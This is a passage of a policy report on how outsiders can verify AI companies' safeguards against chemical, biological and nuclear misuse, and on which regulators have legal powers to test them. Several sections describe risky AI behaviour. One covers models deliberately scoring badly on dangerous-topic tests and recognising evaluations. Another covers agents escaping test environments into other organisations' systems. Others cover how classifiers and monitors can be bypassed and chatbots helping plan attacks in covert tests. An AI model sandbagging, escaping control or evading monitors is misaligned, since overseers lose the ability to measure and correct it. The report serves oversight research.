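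The first reading is sound for chatbots of mid-2025 and beginners with little training, but it is a poor guide to models released a year later. Even so, better answers to written questions are weak evidence of greater uplift, because specialists made the same inference in 2025 and overestimated what novices would achieve. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than another question set, and it would be affordable. The original cost $1.9 million, and METR suggests running one about every six months. METR adds that this timetable suits closed models, whose developers can tighten their safety measures after a bad result. Open-weight developers cannot, and RAND found the biological capabilities of several open-weight models to be quite comparable to those of frontier models.

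A worse problem for verification is that test results may understate what a model can do. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models can deliberately score badly on questions about dangerous subjects while scoring normally on others. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could train its model to do this, or test it with few attempts and no tools. More capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently even if nobody intended it. A low score is therefore weak evidence unless testers can show that they tried hard to get a high one, and how hard they can try depends on their access to the model.

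### Chemistry and radiation

Testers have given chemical weapons much less attention than biological ones. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an article in a specialist newsletter, points out that OpenAI puts the two in one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. This works only if a model's chemical and biological abilities rise together. If a model became much better at planning chemical synthesis while its virology scores stayed level, the biological tests would not detect the change.

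ChemSafetyBench contains more than 30,000 prompts about the properties, legality and synthesis of chemicals, and WMDP, an older question set on hazardous knowledge, has a chemistry section. They measure what a model knows or whether it refuses to answer, but do not compare how people perform with and without AI. The contractor Signature Science (2026) designs laboratory tests of chemical as well as biological uplift, so the method is available, but the company's announcement gives no results.

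The newsletter also presents the gap as a finding of the OPCW's working group. That overstates its evidence, because the commentary it cites dates from November 2025, four months before the group published its report. The criticism is still reasonable. Researchers could run a trial in which beginners make a harmless compound that requires similar skills, and measuring its yield and purity would be easier than counting virus particles.

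The lack of published radiological tests is easier to defend, because the main obstacle to building a radiological weapon is obtaining a radioactive source. For nuclear weapons, secrecy limits outside testing more than a shortage of questions does.

### Computation as a substitute

Because a model's capabilities are hard to measure, governments have often used the amount of computation in its training instead. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

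The second American figure was an attempt to catch small specialised models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* contrasts them with general-purpose AI, where capability grows fairly predictably with computation and data. A common estimate of training computation is

*operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × units of training data*

The largest version of Evo 2, one of the genome models used to design working bacteriophages, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. Its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold but about 20 times the American threshold for biology. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters, which took roughly 10²² operations. It would have fallen below both thresholds, although it generated 12 of the 16 working genomes.

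A threshold on training operations low enough to cover Evo 1 would also cover many harmless scientific models. It would also leave out the computation users add later by having a model reason for longer or make more attempts.

A company can't lower the count by making the model answer badly, so the count would work well as a trigger for testing general-purpose models. For biological design tools, the training data would probably be a better trigger, because leaving viruses that infect people out of Evo 2's training data limited the model more than its size did.

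## What safeguards AI companies apply and how outsiders can test them

When a developer thinks a model may have crossed a capability threshold, it usually releases the model with added protections. Anthropic did this in May 2025, releasing Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic describes activating them as precautionary and says the limits on use focused narrowly on certain tasks related to CBRN weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong. These include filters, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

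OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar layers of safeguards. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it trains its models to handle dual-use biology requests safely and continuously monitors for abuse. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it described a two-stage monitor in which a fast program picks out conversations about biology and a slower model judges which are dangerous. A Google DeepMind team investigates suspicious activity across the company's models. All three companies also vet users for trusted access. Their lists of safeguards are so alike that a verifier can learn little about whose protections work better by comparing them.

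### Leaving out data and training models to refuse

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. The makers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect people. According to Enikos.gr, a Greek news site that relayed a New York Times analysis, they later trained the model further on a family of harmless viruses before it designed new ones. That step was legitimate, but this safeguard is limited because later training can also teach a model the dangerous material its makers left out.

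Removing a subject from the training data hinders scientists who study it, such as vaccine researchers who would like a genome model that works well on human viruses. The harm could be greater for general-purpose models, since much of the text that explains dangerous viruses also explains how to treat them. To confirm that the removal works, an outsider would need to see what the developer removed and test the model with its other protections switched off. The outsider would also want to know how much extra training would restore the ability.

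Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This stops people who ask plainly for help with a weapon, but it depends on how the model interprets a request, and a legitimate question about a disease can look much like a dangerous one. A fair test needs both kinds of question, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones. Testers of a model's public version often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. To test refusal training alone, they need a version without the filters, which only the developer can provide.

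### Filters on questions and answers

The separate filters, called classifiers, are AI models that score text for signs of danger. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described classifiers that read the user's question and then the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Slower classifiers would examine conversations afterwards, with a cheap model scanning everything and a stronger one checking whatever seemed suspicious.

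Anthropic's leading models depend heavily on this layer of safeguards. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different levels of protection. Fable is for general use and has extra protections in fields such as biology, while Mythos has fewer restrictions. The public version's weights therefore also contain the restricted abilities.

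Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to the older Opus 4.8 in "less than 5% of sessions", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. The figure covers biology, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. It is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so a working biologist would have triggered the classifiers far more often.

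Outsiders can test a classifier by trying to get past it, but a classifier that blocks every attempt may still let some attacks through. If it blocks all of 300 independent attempts, a standard statistical rule implies that the true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, someone making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The calculation also assumes that real attackers try the same kinds of request as the testers, but a skilled attacker would look for something the testers had missed.

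A classifier protects only the conversations it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The article draws on a Risk Report that Anthropic published that August. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but testers who used only the public product would not have found the gap. Checking a company's own protections therefore raises the problem of completeness again, because an inspector would need a list of every route by which people reach the model and records showing that the classifier was active on each.

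### Why most flagged users are innocent

A classifier can block a request automatically, but a person should review the case before a company bans a scientist or calls the police. The number of cases people have to review depends on how rare the dangerous ones are.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 concern weapons. Its classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second, slower check then keeps the flag on 90% of the weapons conversations it receives and clears 95% of the others.

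| Invented example, per day | Weapons-related | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 89 | about 500 |

After the first stage, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%*

Although the classifier is right about innocent users 99.9% of the time, about 99 of every 100 conversations it flags are innocent. For even half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

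The false alarms would also fall mainly on people asking about biology or chemistry. If 100,000 of the conversations were about these subjects and accounted for nearly all the false alarms, about one in ten of those conversations would trigger the classifier.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, reviewing the first-stage flags would take 1,683 hours a day, or about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. A company with 50 reviewers could review less than a quarter of them. With the second check, 13 people could review the remaining flags, but about 85% of those flags would be wrong and 11 of the 100 dangerous conversations would have been missed. A stricter second check would reduce the work further but miss more cases.

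Ten minutes is probably too little for a serious case, because a reviewer may have to read weeks of messages and understand the science. An outsider checking whether monitoring works should therefore ask how many trained reviewers the company has and how many flags remain unexamined, as well as how accurate the classifier is.

### Vetting users

Trusted access is meant to spare legitimate scientists these false alarms. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would relax the filters for applicants it judged to be trustworthy and to have a beneficial use in mind. Vetting stops anonymous users from reaching the strongest abilities, but it also brings delay and paperwork, which a large drug company can handle more easily than a small university group or a scientist in a country with few recognised institutions.

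An impressive employer does not prove that a user's project is safe. Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that hid a weapons programme behind civilian medicine, could have shown a vetting team real laboratories and qualified staff. An AI company would also have to ask what the project is for and who is paying for it, and then check whether the user keeps to the stated purpose.

The best outside test of vetting would copy the American investigators who obtained a radioactive materials licence for a company that existed only on paper. Inspectors could apply for trusted access with invented credentials and see whether the company checks them. They should also submit genuine applications from small laboratories, because a company could pass the first test by rejecting every applicant it didn't recognise, including legitimate scientists.

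### What Anthropic found in its own records

Monitoring accounts over time can reveal a purpose that no single question shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on such monitoring, describing five biological cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development.

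In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would alter a mosquito-borne virus so that it spread more easily and evaded the immune system. The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Anthropic's models from countries the company does not serve.

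Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days and began sending biology requests to more permissive models from other developers. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents. A block by one company may therefore only lead the user to switch to another company's model, and a ban may not last.

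The second case involved how bird flu adapts to mammals. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The data the researcher analysed suggested that the group probably had the virus in its laboratory.

The classifiers largely did not block the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for a state-associated laboratory that studies the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, state-supported researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic says its classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could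 cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts working on new compounds. The company concludes that only vetted users should have access to its models' strongest biological capabilities.

Anthropic's own account is less reassuring than the news reports, which emphasised that it had blocked dangerous requests. Only the first case began with a complete block, and even that project later got some help. The cases also do not establish that any state was building a weapon. Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and each project could have had a medical purpose.

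The cases do show that an AI company can learn things that no treaty body could. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in official progress reports. A foreign government would see at most the vague report, but Anthropic could see the instruction. The annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention contain nothing comparable. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

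This is useful intelligence, but a private company decides what to look for and whom to tell. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists. That precaution is reasonable, but it prevents other states and independent experts from checking the account. Enikos.gr reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, praised the monitoring, provided Anthropic's description was accurate. The company also has commercial reasons to draw attention to foreign misuse, since the same publication accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models.

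Monitoring reduces scientists' privacy. Some customers use services that promise not to store their conversations, which protects unpublished research and trade secrets. But the platform in the first case used such a service to hide its content, and Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some data. To test whether monitoring works, an outside auditor could take a random sample of flags, with names removed, and trace each one from the first alert to the final decision. The auditor would also need a sample of unflagged conversations to look for cases the monitoring missed.

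### Keeping the weights from thieves

The filters, vetting and monitoring all run on the company's servers, so someone who stole the weights would have the model without any of them. Anthropic therefore planned in 2024 to require more than one person to approve access to the weights, limit how long each permission lasted, and place fake weights on its systems to expose intruders. These controls barely affect outside scientists, though they slow down the company's own researchers.

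In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, and that a reliable way around the filters was more likely to cause this than theft.

RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. The fourth is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but does not promise to reach it unilaterally. The fifth is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. Anthropic (2026), announcing its February policy, notes that RAND calls this level "currently not possible". Company security is weakest against states, which is awkward because nonproliferation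 treaties deal mainly with states.

Outsiders can hire specialists to try to break in, and can check who had access to the weights. A successful break-in would prove a weakness, but if the specialists fail, others might still succeed.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many of a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the collected answers contain little biology, probably because general reasoning is useful in every field. The original company's protections do not carry over to the copy. The accusation against Alibaba comes from a competitor, but an independent laboratory could test the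 technical finding.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if those measures were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

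Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also admitted that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because neither quick biology tests nor slower laboratory trials could settle how high the risk was. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act, and the company saw little interest from the US federal government in safety rules.

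Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. They note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that the old pledge gave the company a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause, and that the new policy did not weaken any protection already in place. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use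 it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors at the frontier have strong protections and Anthropic's fall short. Both promises apply only to models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model could therefore give serious help with a biological weapon without triggering either promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. The new policy also leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this.

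Anthropic's argument about competition is persuasive, and an honest policy is better than a promise it did not expect to keep. But the change leaves verifiers worse off. Under the old policy, an outsider who could show that a model was dangerous and poorly protected could also show that releasing it broke a commitment. Anthropic could now publish a report judging a model's risk unacceptably high and still release it without breaking any rule.

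In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. In some cases, independent experts also review the Risk Reports, with access to nearly all the text, and publish their disagreements. This is more than most companies have offered, but the experts review only Anthropic's description of its protections and have no right to test the protections themselves. Anthropic also revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and one revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

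### Tests without warning

Most outside testing of AI models is arranged with the company, which therefore knows who the testers are and roughly when they will test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested the four models in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge, and that all four eventually supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. The scenarios were conventional attacks, so the results, published in November, do not measure the companies' protections against CBRN weapons.

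The method would suit those protections well, because the testers experience what an ordinary customer would and the company cannot prepare. But it needs more trials than the GAO ran. The agency acknowledged that it had run too few to reach statistical significance or compare the products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

Covert testers also can't see what happens inside the company. Two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Another company suspended an account only after the testing had ended. An inspectorate could settle such questions by telling the company afterwards which accounts were tests and asking for its records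 of them. It could then see which layer of safeguards responded, how quickly, and whether a human reviewed the case.

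## Who has the legal power to examine an AI company

An inspectorate could obtain a company's records of a secret test only if it had a legal right to them or the company agreed to share them. Government involvement can carry very different powers, though news reports tend to call all of it "oversight".

A government can require a company to publish a plan for assessing and reducing dangers. Outsiders can then compare the plan with whatever conduct they can observe from outside the company. A government can also require an audit, in which an independent auditor examines internal records and judges whether the company did what it said it would. The strongest power is to enter and test, which lets officials examine the model, records or premises without the company's consent. National law gives chemical inspectors this power over phosgene plants.

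| Instrument | Who it covers | Does it name CBRN? | Who may check | What they may demand | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models offered in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, in the preamble and the code | The European Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents, answers, access to the model, corrective measures | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
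| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Yes | The attorney general; the state emergency office receives reports | A published plan, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Yes | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general | A published plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
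| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | No, only cyber capabilities | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Nothing; a developer may offer up to 30 days' access | None |
| Federal testing agreements | Developers that sign | Biological and chemical risks | The testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency | Whatever the agreement allows | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree | Biological and chemical risks are among its subjects | The institute's staff | Nothing by law | None |
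| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Only in a separate, non-binding framework | The internet regulator and other ministries | A security assessment, explanations of data and algorithms, technical help | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |

### What the European Union can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. It presumes that models above its computation threshold carry "systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. The Act's preamble lists lower barriers to CBRN weapons as an example of such a risk.

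The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers help that makes weapons much easier to obtain and help that makes an attack much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. Anthropic therefore has to assess radiological and nuclear risks for the European Union even though its own policy now leaves them out. But each signatory can propose how much risk is acceptable.

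These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The Act allows evaluators to work through the model's ordinary programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including access to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The power to evaluate does not extend to searching the developer's offices, because the article on evaluations provides only for access to the model.

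The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with companies, which its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes as the "first tool of choice". A request for information is a stronger step. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and that the AI Office can move on to an evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

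A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

### How Brussels has used its powers

So far the Commission has asked companies for information. The first formal requests probably date from 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers and saw the process at first hand (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

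Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and sources disagree about whether companies must answer such a request. Mondaq says that companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* says that refusing an information request is itself punishable. Nobody has tested this, because every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

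The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Inspectors of declared nuclear sites once had the same problem, because a right to demand information is of limited use to officials who don't know there is something to ask about.

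The incidents also exposed a dispute about when the Act applies. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover an accident during a test. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Even if the courts accept this, it helps little with weapons, because a model that gave excellent advice on pathogens to the company's own staff would not have escaped. Still, the Act requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, so officials should at least learn that such a model exists.

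Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that by mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction. In November, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were still urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. In their open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

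None of the questions the Commission has publicly described was specifically about CBRN. Virkkunen has said that the risks are now mainly in cybersecurity, and has described biological weapons as a more serious future danger (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). That view is hard to reconcile with the decisions of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have applied extra protections against biological misuse since 2025.

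Staffing may explain some of the caution. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission plans to help build a European capacity to evaluate models. Until that capacity exists, the Commission would probably have to hire many of the specialists who work for the companies.

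### American state laws

In the United States, the states have written the binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One possible cause is expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, so it contains a simple legal version of uplift.

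Under SB 53, the company writes its own plan but must follow it and must not make materially false statements about it. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding until the developer withdraws it. A developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

California receives two kinds of report that the public does not see in full. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which cover part of what the European exemption for testing leaves out. But the state cannot demand to test a model to check whether a summary is true. Employees may be its best source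 of contrary evidence, and the law protects them if they report a serious danger. This protection may be more useful than it looks, since defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the Californian law, but it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates a specialised office to oversee developers. That office could become competent at reviewing companies' plans, but it will not be an inspectorate.

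Illinois's SB 315 adds the missing intermediate power by requiring annual audits from 2028, so someone other than the developer will have to examine the evidence behind the published plan. An audit might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological filters for contractors. But an audit is only as demanding as the standard it checks against, so a developer that promises to run two weak tests can pass by running them.

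The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. That protection might attract companies that would otherwise resist scrutiny, but it could also lead them to seek the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither version would have allowed officials to enter a company and test its models.

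All of these state laws face some legal uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Washington's voluntary route

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

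The tests concern cyber capabilities, and the order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. They finished it that month, but it was reportedly still unpublished in September, so outsiders cannot tell what participating companies have agreed to.

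CBRN testing belongs mainly to a different body, the centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that measured DeepSeek V4 Pro. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to the centre before the June order.

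CAISI is also supposed to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to ensure American dominance of international standards. Other countries would therefore hesitate to accept its certificate that an American model is safe, even if its technical work is excellent.

In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to the National Law Review, these include keeping tamper-resistant records, using independent auditors and reporting incidents to the government. But they define an incident as significant *uninstructed* action by an AI agent, which excludes actions prompted by an attacker. A model helping a user with a weapon at the user's request would normally not count either.

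The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers companies' controls more generally. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The commitment to an external auditor is useful, but no court can enforce it. A company that ended its audits would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

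### Compulsion without inspection

Before the government promised not to license models, it had shown that it could stop one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic responded by disabling both models altogether.

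The department relied on two provisions of export control law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other restricts exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this application of the law unprecedented because it controlled the mere use of a model. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The government could switch off a model but had no public procedure for establishing whether the model was dangerous.

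The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can legally demand evidence. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on incidents and protections, and it later required Anthropic executives to testify, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). These demands might reveal more about company safeguards than any voluntary agreement has. However, the FTC is looking for harm to consumers and deceptive claims. It could pursue a company for lying about its biological filters, but it would find it much harder to act against a company that honestly described weak ones.

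### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and tests models by agreement with their developers. No law requires a company to hand over a model, repeat a failed test or delay a release. The institute has a strong technical reputation and can often test models before release, which companies value because it finds flaws they have missed. But its access depends on their continued consent. If a report badly damaged one developer, the institute might not be given the next model to test, and outsiders cannot tell whether this risk affects what it publishes. Police who suspected a weapons crime could obtain a warrant to search a company, but they would then be investigating a crime rather than assessing whether a model was safe to release.

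China's formal powers are wider than those of Britain or the US federal government, and come close to a power to enter a company and test its systems. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments of AI services offered to the public that can influence opinion, and let several ministries inspect providers. A provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help.

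The measures were written mainly to control content, however, and do not name CBRN weapons. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, does. It warns that AI could lower the skill needed to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. The advice is sensible, but ignoring it carries no penalty. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in mainland China. A company could thus have its chatbot's political answers checked thoroughly without ever being required to test what a foreign biologist could do with its published weights.

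### Should testing be voluntary?

Speed is a good reason to rely on testing agreements rather than legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and the technology changed greatly in that time. Two parties can sign a testing agreement in weeks and revise it when a new kind of model appears.

Supporters also expect companies to be more candid. Engineers may show a friendly tester a worrying result that they would send to the lawyers first if it could lead to a fine. The American investigation lends this concern some support, because the FTC has included METR, the independent group that both companies used to examine their incidents. Some companies will invite fewer evaluators if doing so also creates evidence for a prosecutor.

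Testing an AI model for dangerous nuclear knowledge also depends on secret information. The nuclear weapons agency that worked with Anthropic cannot publish its questions, and a regulator that had to defend a test result in court might have to reveal why an answer was dangerous. Voluntary cooperation avoids this problem, but a law could also require a developer to admit testers with security clearance and still keep the testers' questions secret.

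AI companies' record on candour is mixed at best. The AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient, and Infobae cites reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI delayed telling the American authorities about some incidents. More fundamentally, a company can refuse a voluntary test, limit its scope or withdraw. A careless developer has the most reason to do so, which leaves its competitors with a burden of testing that it avoids.

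The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, assess the evaluations first. The proposal was written for cyber tests, but it would suit biological and chemical ones at least as well.

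Companies may also have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses how much machinery the order creates, even though it is voluntary in form. After the action against Anthropic, a developer asked to share a model might reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined. Such pressure can secure access, but it sets no clear limits on what officials may ask of a company, and the public has no assurance that they will ask the same of every company.

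Voluntary testing is a good way for governments to learn what models can do, and it should continue. But it is weak as verification because the company decides whether to be tested. A legal duty to admit testers, combined with protection for evaluators and for honest early reports, would keep most of the benefits of voluntary testing.

### Who falls outside

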